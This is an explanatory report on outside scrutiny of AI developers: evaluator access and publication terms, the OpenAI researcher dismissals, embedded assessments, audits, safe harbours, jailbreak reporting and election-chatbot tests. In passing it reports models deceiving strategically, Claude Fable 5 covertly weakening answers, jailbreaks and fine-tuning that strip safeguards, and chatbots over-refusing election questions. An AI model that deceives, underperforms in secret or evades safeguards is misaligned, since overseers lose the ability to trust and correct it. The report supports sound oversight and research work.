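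Closer access also gives evaluators more chances to cause harm. Irregular has had faulty test environments, which are a serious problem in its work because the model in a hacking test is told to attack whatever it can reach. If the environment has a gap, the model may attack a real organisation while following its instructions. AISI's July incident shows that public testers face the same danger. Independence from the developer does not reduce this danger, and may increase it if neither organisation is sure who should be watching the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators and developers to report such incidents. Any outside organisation the model attacked would also need to know, but the evaluator and the developer would both have reasons to delay telling it.

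### What evaluators may publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how much control a developer can keep. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and, it says, to ensure accuracy. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. If Larkfield used the same terms, an evaluator that discovered before launch that Heron deceived users would need Larkfield's written approval to disclose it. One excerpt gives researchers more freedom with results from publicly available versions.

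The need for approval has not stopped evaluators from publishing. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published assessments of OpenAI models after a review of this kind. Apollo has also published harsh findings about Anthropic, reporting in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. However, readers normally can't tell whether anything was removed from a report before publication.

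### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the company's staff to explain the records. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they had followed the company's working norms at the time. They wrote that policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time" and that close communication with outsiders was essential to building trust. They also denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

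Each described a different reason for dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
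- Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it remained. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired committed a "breach of trust". The company told ABC News, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations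 and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the firings, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). METR declined to comment to NPR.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit, and the researchers have an interest in an account that favours them. The two versions are also partly compatible, because someone can break a rule on sensitive information while sincerely trying to help an outside investigation, especially if the rules are new.

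Whoever is right, employees who saw the company's contact with METR lose his job, and don't know why, may answer METR's questions more cautiously. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also make it easier for the company to show that an employee had broken them.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give auditors much narrower access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

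### Inside OpenAI, within limits

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists METR as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's work from the inside. The others are Apollo Research, the non-profit research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a few models, at least one of them internal-only, along with selected tests and records. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

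Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR's first assessment will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks a lot like contract work, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. The article also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but an evaluator that might be bought by the company it assesses has an unusually large conflict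 of interest. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The rules on talking to staff are directly relevant to the October dispute. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

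Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a decent case for this restriction, since an offhand remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

The new publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about internal-only models, although the most serious risks may first appear in them. The full version of its report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight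 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The evaluators' right to describe the limits on their work may be the pilots' most useful feature. Even the terms of the older contracts were confidential, so a reader could mistake a narrow test for a thorough one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The pilots' reports should at least show whether evaluators lacked access or resources.

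### When rivals test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, without a third party and with some outer safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August. Anthropic's tests put models into long, simulated, high-stakes situations that ordinary testing might miss. Anthropic says in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* that designing these scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore.

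Neither company did clearly better. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, but was more worried about some other OpenAI models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

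A rival company that tests a model has the skill and computing power that non-profit evaluators often lack, and it doesn't need the developer's fees. It has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but it also knows that its own model will be tested next, so the two might quietly go easy on each other. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, neither had to show the other an unreleased model, and either could withdraw. TechCrunch reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service. An OpenAI co-founder said the two events were unrelated. Cross-tests help companies share methods and find faults they missed, but they are a weak form of audit, because the public has to trust two companies that share an interest in avoiding strict rules.

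### An auditor that nobody has defined

The Joint Commitment requires its signatories to engage an external auditor. Desai (2026) points out in a Fortune opinion article, *Schellman CEO*, that the commitment doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest.

As Desai describes it, the accord would not stop Larkfield from hiring the firm that helped design Heron's biology filters and asking it to assess only those filters. If the firm wrote a favourable report, customers could then read that Heron had passed an independent audit, even though the firm had assessed its own work and nobody had examined Heron's hacking abilities.

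Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would probably bring business to firms like Schellman. That is a reason to examine the remedies closely, but not to dismiss the complaint. Desai also concedes that assurance firms lack some of the necessary skills. They know how to check controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, and neither background is enough to assess everything. Desai warns, too, that smaller developers may not be able to afford expensive audits.

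According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded pilots as a way of living up to the accord, and he finds this plausible. If the pilots do meet the accord's terms, a company can choose its assessors, approve the people they send and decide what they see, and still keep its promise of external assessment.

Auditors may also have little to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An AI auditor may have no equivalent of accounting rules to apply, only a safety framework that the company wrote for itself.

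### What pollution auditors in Gujarat did when someone checked

The best evidence on how to make paid auditors honest comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system.

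The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
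- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulates (fine solid matter in the air), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

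Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character. This is relevant to the argument over METR's friendships and beliefs, because evaluators' honesty may depend less on their intentions than on whether a client can replace them and whether someone is likely to check their reports.

The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. Three of the changes could plausibly carry over to AI.

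Random assignment would need a body outside the companies to keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk, vet their security in advance and draw names. Larkfield could object to an evaluator on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest, but could not pick the replacement. The list would be short, so Larkfield would often get the same teams again, but no evaluator could win the work by being lenient.

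An easier option is a central fund that pays evaluators a fixed rate. Developers could pay into it, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. The fund could also buy the computing power that evaluators now receive as a favour. METR's reliance on donors gives it some of the same separation from developers, but donations may not grow as fast as the cost of testing.

Back-checks take little work for what they achieve. If someone rechecks one result in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten results has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of having at least one of them rechecked. With only six companies under the Joint Commitment, it would make more sense to recheck a fifth of the results within each audit than a fifth of the audits. Developers would have to keep the exact model version the first evaluator tested, along with the instructions and scoring rules. Results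 could still differ slightly by chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

Auditing AI safety differs from auditing air pollution in measurement and enforcement. Particulates have an agreed unit and a legal limit, whereas most claims about AI safety have neither. Back-checks would work best for claims with a number fixed in advance, such as a maximum score on a biology test, and poorly for a general claim that a model is safe. In Gujarat, the largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Under the Joint Commitment, no regulator is in place to punish what an auditor finds.

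## What do universities and independent researchers contribute, and on what terms?

The doctoral student who got round Heron's filters had no contract with Larkfield, which did not choose or pay her and had no right to approve what she wrote. Academics and unpaid outsiders have this freedom, which contracted evaluators mostly lack, and they have used it to find faults and change some company policies. But companies own most of the important models they study and write the terms of use. In 2026, several leading developers still have no proper channel for reporting that someone has broken a model's safeguards.

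### How outside research has changed company practice

After a model is released, outsiders often find faults that the developer's testers missed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples from 2023 and early 2024. Some researchers got forbidden answers by asking in languages that are rare in training data, and others by using persuasion. Still others removed models' safeguards by retraining them through the companies' online services, with methods the services did not detect.

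Outsiders can't easily tell which paper led to which repair, but policy changes are easier to trace, and two are fairly clear.

The first came from the same paper, which proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. OpenAI already had one for security research. After seeing an early draft of the paper, the company extended the promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although according to the paper it was still unclear which activities the new wording protected.

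The second concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed that Fable would give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI without notifying users. Its limits on biology and hacking came with a visible notice. AI researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee all objected, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* correctly reports that Anthropic kept the restriction itself, but seems to be wrong in saying that the model's documentation did not mention it.

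Both companies conceded little. OpenAI gave up the right to sue people it probably had little interest in suing, and Anthropic added a notice to a limit that it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. These changes show that researchers can improve the terms they work under, but not that researchers can persuade a company to hold back a product.

### How far universities depend on industry

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92%), and universities working alone built one. Companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. OpenAI produced 19 of the 95. Between 2014 and 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the two most productive universities, produced 26 each.

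Computing power explains much of the gap. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a university cluster that stayed the same size for three years would have ended up with about 1/36 of its original share of the total (3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 36).

These figures probably overstate how dependent safety research is. The list of notable models is hand-picked, partly for state-of-the-art performance, which favours expensive projects. Researchers can also find ways round a frontier model's safeguards without training one themselves, and Heron's student needed only an account. The shortage matters more for questions about training, such as whether different data would have made Heron more honest. Answering them requires computing power and usually the training code, and developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

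Industry also takes part in research on how to keep researchers independent. The main 2025 proposal for reporting flaws had 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The team behind FLARE-AI, a reporting tool described below, includes a Google employee and consulted nine people from developers. Developers are more likely to use a system they helped to design, and they would have to do a good deal under these proposals. But someone whose employer or funder builds the models has a reason not to ask too much of developers.

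### Three routes to a model

What a researcher can find out depends on how they reach the model.

| Route | What the researcher gets | Questions it suits | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers, through a website or a program | Can people get dangerous, biased or false answers from the product? | Whether a filter, the model or the website blocked a request |
| Special researcher access | Often free credits, and sometimes a deeper view, such as the scores behind each word | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Whatever the company declines to share |
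| Open weights | A copy to run, inspect and retrain | What happens inside the model, and does retraining remove its safeguards? | How the company's closed products behave, and who misuses them |

The public interface is the easiest route and the only one that shows what ordinary users face. It is also the least stable, because a company can alter or withdraw a model halfway through a study, and a second team may then be unable to repeat the first team's test. Researchers may also test a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. In the Fable episode, this would have happened to anyone who used the model's answers to measure how well it could do AI research.

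Researchers with special access can answer deeper questions, but the company chooses who gets it. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants sometimes never heard back, and that researchers strongly suspected it helped to know someone at OpenAI. These reports came from informal conversations among people already in the field, so they are weak evidence of favouritism, though better evidence that companies did not explain their decisions.

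With open weights, a researcher can run the same model for years and has no account that the company can suspend. This partly explains why so much early work on breaking safeguards used Meta's Llama models. Researchers are still bound by the licence, and Llama 2's ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Findings may also not carry over to closed products, which often have filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

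Heron's student used the first route, so she could not tell why her six questions worked. Larkfield's filter might have checked each question separately, or it might have checked all six together and failed to detect their purpose. Each problem needs a different fix, and only someone with deeper access could tell which explanation was right.

### Why researchers hold back

The terms of service of most leading AI systems forbid users from trying to make the model misbehave, which is what safety testers do. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research by early 2024, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of one artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. It gave no warning or explanation, and the closures quickly cost the artist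 hundreds of dollars.

A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. A US company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law, which forbids bypassing some technical locks. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs fault-reporting programmes, explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily extend to all AI research.

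Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, because of these risks, choose milder attacks over dangerous ones or share a finding only with close contacts. Criminals don't hold back in this way, so the rules may discourage careful people from looking for faults that careless or malicious people are already using.

A researcher who finds something serious may have no effective way to report it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They suggest that companies may be reluctant to acknowledge reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that the company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible,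 but understaffing could also explain the lack of response.

### Two safe harbours and a shared reporting system

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing faults. It would not be the sole judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend accounts for such research, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did.

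In return, researchers would report faults promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

A criminal could pose as a researcher. The legal promise would protect people based on what they had done, so someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would not qualify. The technical promise is harder to keep because the company has to judge the user while the account is active, when a student testing Heron's biology filters looks much like someone planning an attack.

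The paper suggests that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension. The University of Michigan already acts as a similar go-between for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Advance vetting would work better for professors than for hobbyists, who also find faults, so companies would probably need both vetting and appeals.

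A safe harbour protects researchers only from the company that offers it, so only governments can remove the risk of criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to make a model generate certain material, or even to possess the result, whatever the purpose. Anyone who reports that an image model can produce child sexual abuse material is particularly at risk, because attaching the evidence may itself be illegal.

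*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for anyone who finds a fault to file a standard report stating which system is at fault, how to reproduce the problem and, where relevant, how often it occurs. A central body would pass each report to every affected company, since similar models often share faults and a researcher may tell only one developer. It would also set a date for publication.

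In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency. Three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share such information among themselves, but outsiders can't tell how much they share.

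The same team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. If Heron's student used it, the process would go roughly like this:

1. It asks whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She doesn't know the answer to the first question because Larkfield has the logs. Early testers had complained that the form lacked "unknown" options, and the team fixed this.
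2. She fills in at least six required fields, and more if she has the time. Developers told the team that they need the exact version of the model and how the user reached it, which most existing forms don't ask for separately.
3. She downloads the report, and the tool suggests who should get it: Larkfield, perhaps other developers, and public bodies that coordinate repairs. The tool does not keep a copy unless she chooses to send it, which makes it a less tempting target for thieves.

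In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a single fault to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without their tool, FLARE-AI. They released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software faults since 1988. The centre's staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where the centre is based. They can also issue public notices, but they depend on companies to cooperate. The FLARE-AI team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

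### What companies have adopted

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Companies have since adopted parts of the proposals, mostly for the kinds of faults they are most willing to hear about.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support the researcher if someone else does. These promises are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing through their own programmes.

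OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety problems as well as security faults. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes but excludes some real dangers, such as an attack that works 30% of the time, since an attacker can keep trying. The programme doesn't cover general jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm.

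Anthropic's rules differ between its reporting channels. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security faults in good faith, but it decides who qualifies "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had objected to that condition a year earlier. The policy also does not cover adversarial testing of models. Anthropic invites jailbreak reports by email in the same policy, but does not clearly protect the research behind them.

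Besides the email address, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form for reporting jailbreaks for biological weapons, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that researchers outside the paid programmes have nowhere to report one safely. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their wider complaint is well supported. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any fault-reporting programmes they have.

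Google argues that repairing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary work, so it relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack's method and no confirmation that anyone would act on the report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if repairs do take a long time, that is a reason to want reports sooner.

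The most open channel came about under government pressure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak for hacking. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report such jailbreaks and published a draft scale for grading them from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

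In one of Anthropic's examples, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A shared scale like this would help because developers grade reports themselves, often by private standards, and have a reason to play them down. The draft lets a company raise the calculated grade but not lower it. The company could still choose low scores for the calculation, so an independent grader would be a stronger check.

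### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Companies' most visible payments to independent researchers are bounties, but the larger rewards come with tighter control over publication.

| Channel | Who may take part | Top reward | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | OpenAI, through a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | $35,000 | Anthropic, even after it has fixed the fault |
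| Anthropic's hacking channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | Nothing | The researcher, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made the biology programme permanent. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how much harmful information it judges a jailbreak to reveal.

Biology warrants more secrecy because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has found. This justifies withholding the prompts and the answers, perhaps permanently. It doesn't justify stopping a researcher from saying, once the company has fixed the safeguards, that they failed. Nor does it justify leaving unclear whether the researcher may warn other developers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do. They propose letting researchers tell governments and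 affected companies immediately, and publish a general account after a fix.

Bounties pay for faults someone has already found. Longer research needs salaries and computing power, and its funders have influence earlier because they choose which projects to support. OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 that invites outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Fellows may get more access to the models than almost any academic, but only if OpenAI selects them.

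Pooled funds give each company less say. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. AISI announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The Alignment Project looks more independent because a government institute runs it, but AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

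Public computing schemes help researchers who lack computing power. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource shares computing resources with researchers, and developers contribute credits for using their models. Longpre and colleagues wanted it to help decide which organisations could vet safety testers, so that companies would not make that choice alone. Credits don't override a developer's terms of service, so without a safe harbour, a researcher could win public support to test a model and then lose the account needed to finish the work.

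## What do civil-society groups, journalists and whistleblowers add?

Civil-society groups and journalists read developers' promises and test their chatbots without needing permission, and they collect reports of failures. Whistleblowers reveal facts that outside tests would not. This work has led companies to tighten safeguards and drop gagging clauses. But none of these groups or individuals can order a company to change, and companies often reply with a statement that nobody checks afterwards. Whistleblower laws mostly protect private reports to officials, although some of the most effective disclosures have been public.

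### Watching promises

Promises with deadlines are the easiest to monitor. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a US non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out that xAI had missed the 10 May deadline. TechCrunch reported this and noted that xAI had not acknowledged it on its official channels. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August.

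The publicity may have helped, but xAI had another reason to finish its framework. A few weeks earlier, it had agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which also requires one. Despite the public attention, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D in 2026.

This kind of monitoring takes few resources, but it works only for promises with public results, which excludes most of the Joint Commitment's deadlines.

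### Testing chatbots on voting questions

Safety frameworks set thresholds mainly for weapons, hacking and loss of control. A chatbot that gave someone the wrong voter registration deadline would not cross any of them, so outsiders do much of the public testing for such faults.

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

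Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The non-profit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch of three state elections in 2024, found that Google's Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45% to 60% of the time through the developer interface. But the Gemini website blocked nearly all election questions, so ordinary users would seldom have seen those errors.

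Companies are partly responsible for this weakness in the tests. AlgorithmWatch used the developer interfaces because technical limits on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots stopped it from automating its questions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that researches extremism and disinformation. They had to enter 400 questions into Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable developer interface.

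The headline figures from these tests vary widely, mostly because the testers count different things as failures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers another test, run by Forum AI, whose head used to lead news partnerships at Meta.

| Test | Models | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | 7 | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
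| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | 6 | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| The same answers | 6 | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI | 4 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| The same test | 4 | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

De la Fuente and colleagues classed answers as incomplete if they were correct as far as they went but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. They chose ten states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures probably overstate the national error rate.

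In the ISD test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary voter questions in English, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each score comes from 150 questions asked once, so chance could move a score in the sixties by about eight points either way. The gap between the top two and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the bottom four scores are too close to rank those models reliably.

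Journalists run tests like these too. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information. A company can form such a partnership and still give voters bad answers, so it helps to test the chatbot's answers as well as check that the partnership exists.

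### Checking whether the repair worked

Someone has to repeat the test to show whether Copilot's answers improved, because Microsoft's statement is not evidence that they did. AlgorithmWatch ran repeat tests of this kind in 2024. It told the companies about faults in their chatbots' answers about the 1 September elections in Thuringia and Saxony, then tested the same chatbots on Brandenburg's election three weeks later.

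AlgorithmWatch saw a change in response from Microsoft but not from Google or OpenAI. Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 80% of questions, up from about 35% in August, although it still let through most questions on some topics, especially parties and candidates.

Blocking questions also removes good answers, because only about 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot gave had clear factual errors. The stricter safeguard removed 45 answers for every 100 questions. If the error rate was the same before and after the change, between two and five of those 45 were clearly wrong. The safeguard may still be worthwhile if the chatbot sends people to an official website instead, but much less so if it just refuses.

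Testers can also make their findings easier to act on by sharing their data. When Forum AI published its results, Anthropic said it would welcome reviewing the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). ISD offers researchers its full set of answers and scores on request. If a company has the full answers and scores, it can find the faulty answers or show that the tester was mistaken, and either would be more useful than an exchange of press statements. But the company might fix only its answers to the tested questions, so a retest should include new ones.

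### Collecting reports of failures

Incident databases collect reports of AI failures that would otherwise be scattered across news sites. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from anyone, mostly links to published reports. Its editors decide whether each report describes harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies more on automation for its incident monitor. Software gathers news articles, and AI summarises and classifies each event.

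For example, the OECD entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* began with press reports that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team. The monitor's categories include incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, where harm is plausible but has not happened. The AI-written explanation classifies the event as a hazard, on the grounds that removing the team could make future harm more likely and that nobody had reported actual harm.

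The OECD summary states the disbanding as fact and does not mention that OpenAI denied it. The page labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but someone who downloaded a thousand entries to count them would probably never read the warning. The entry is also odd to count, because it records a company's staffing decision rather than something an AI system did.

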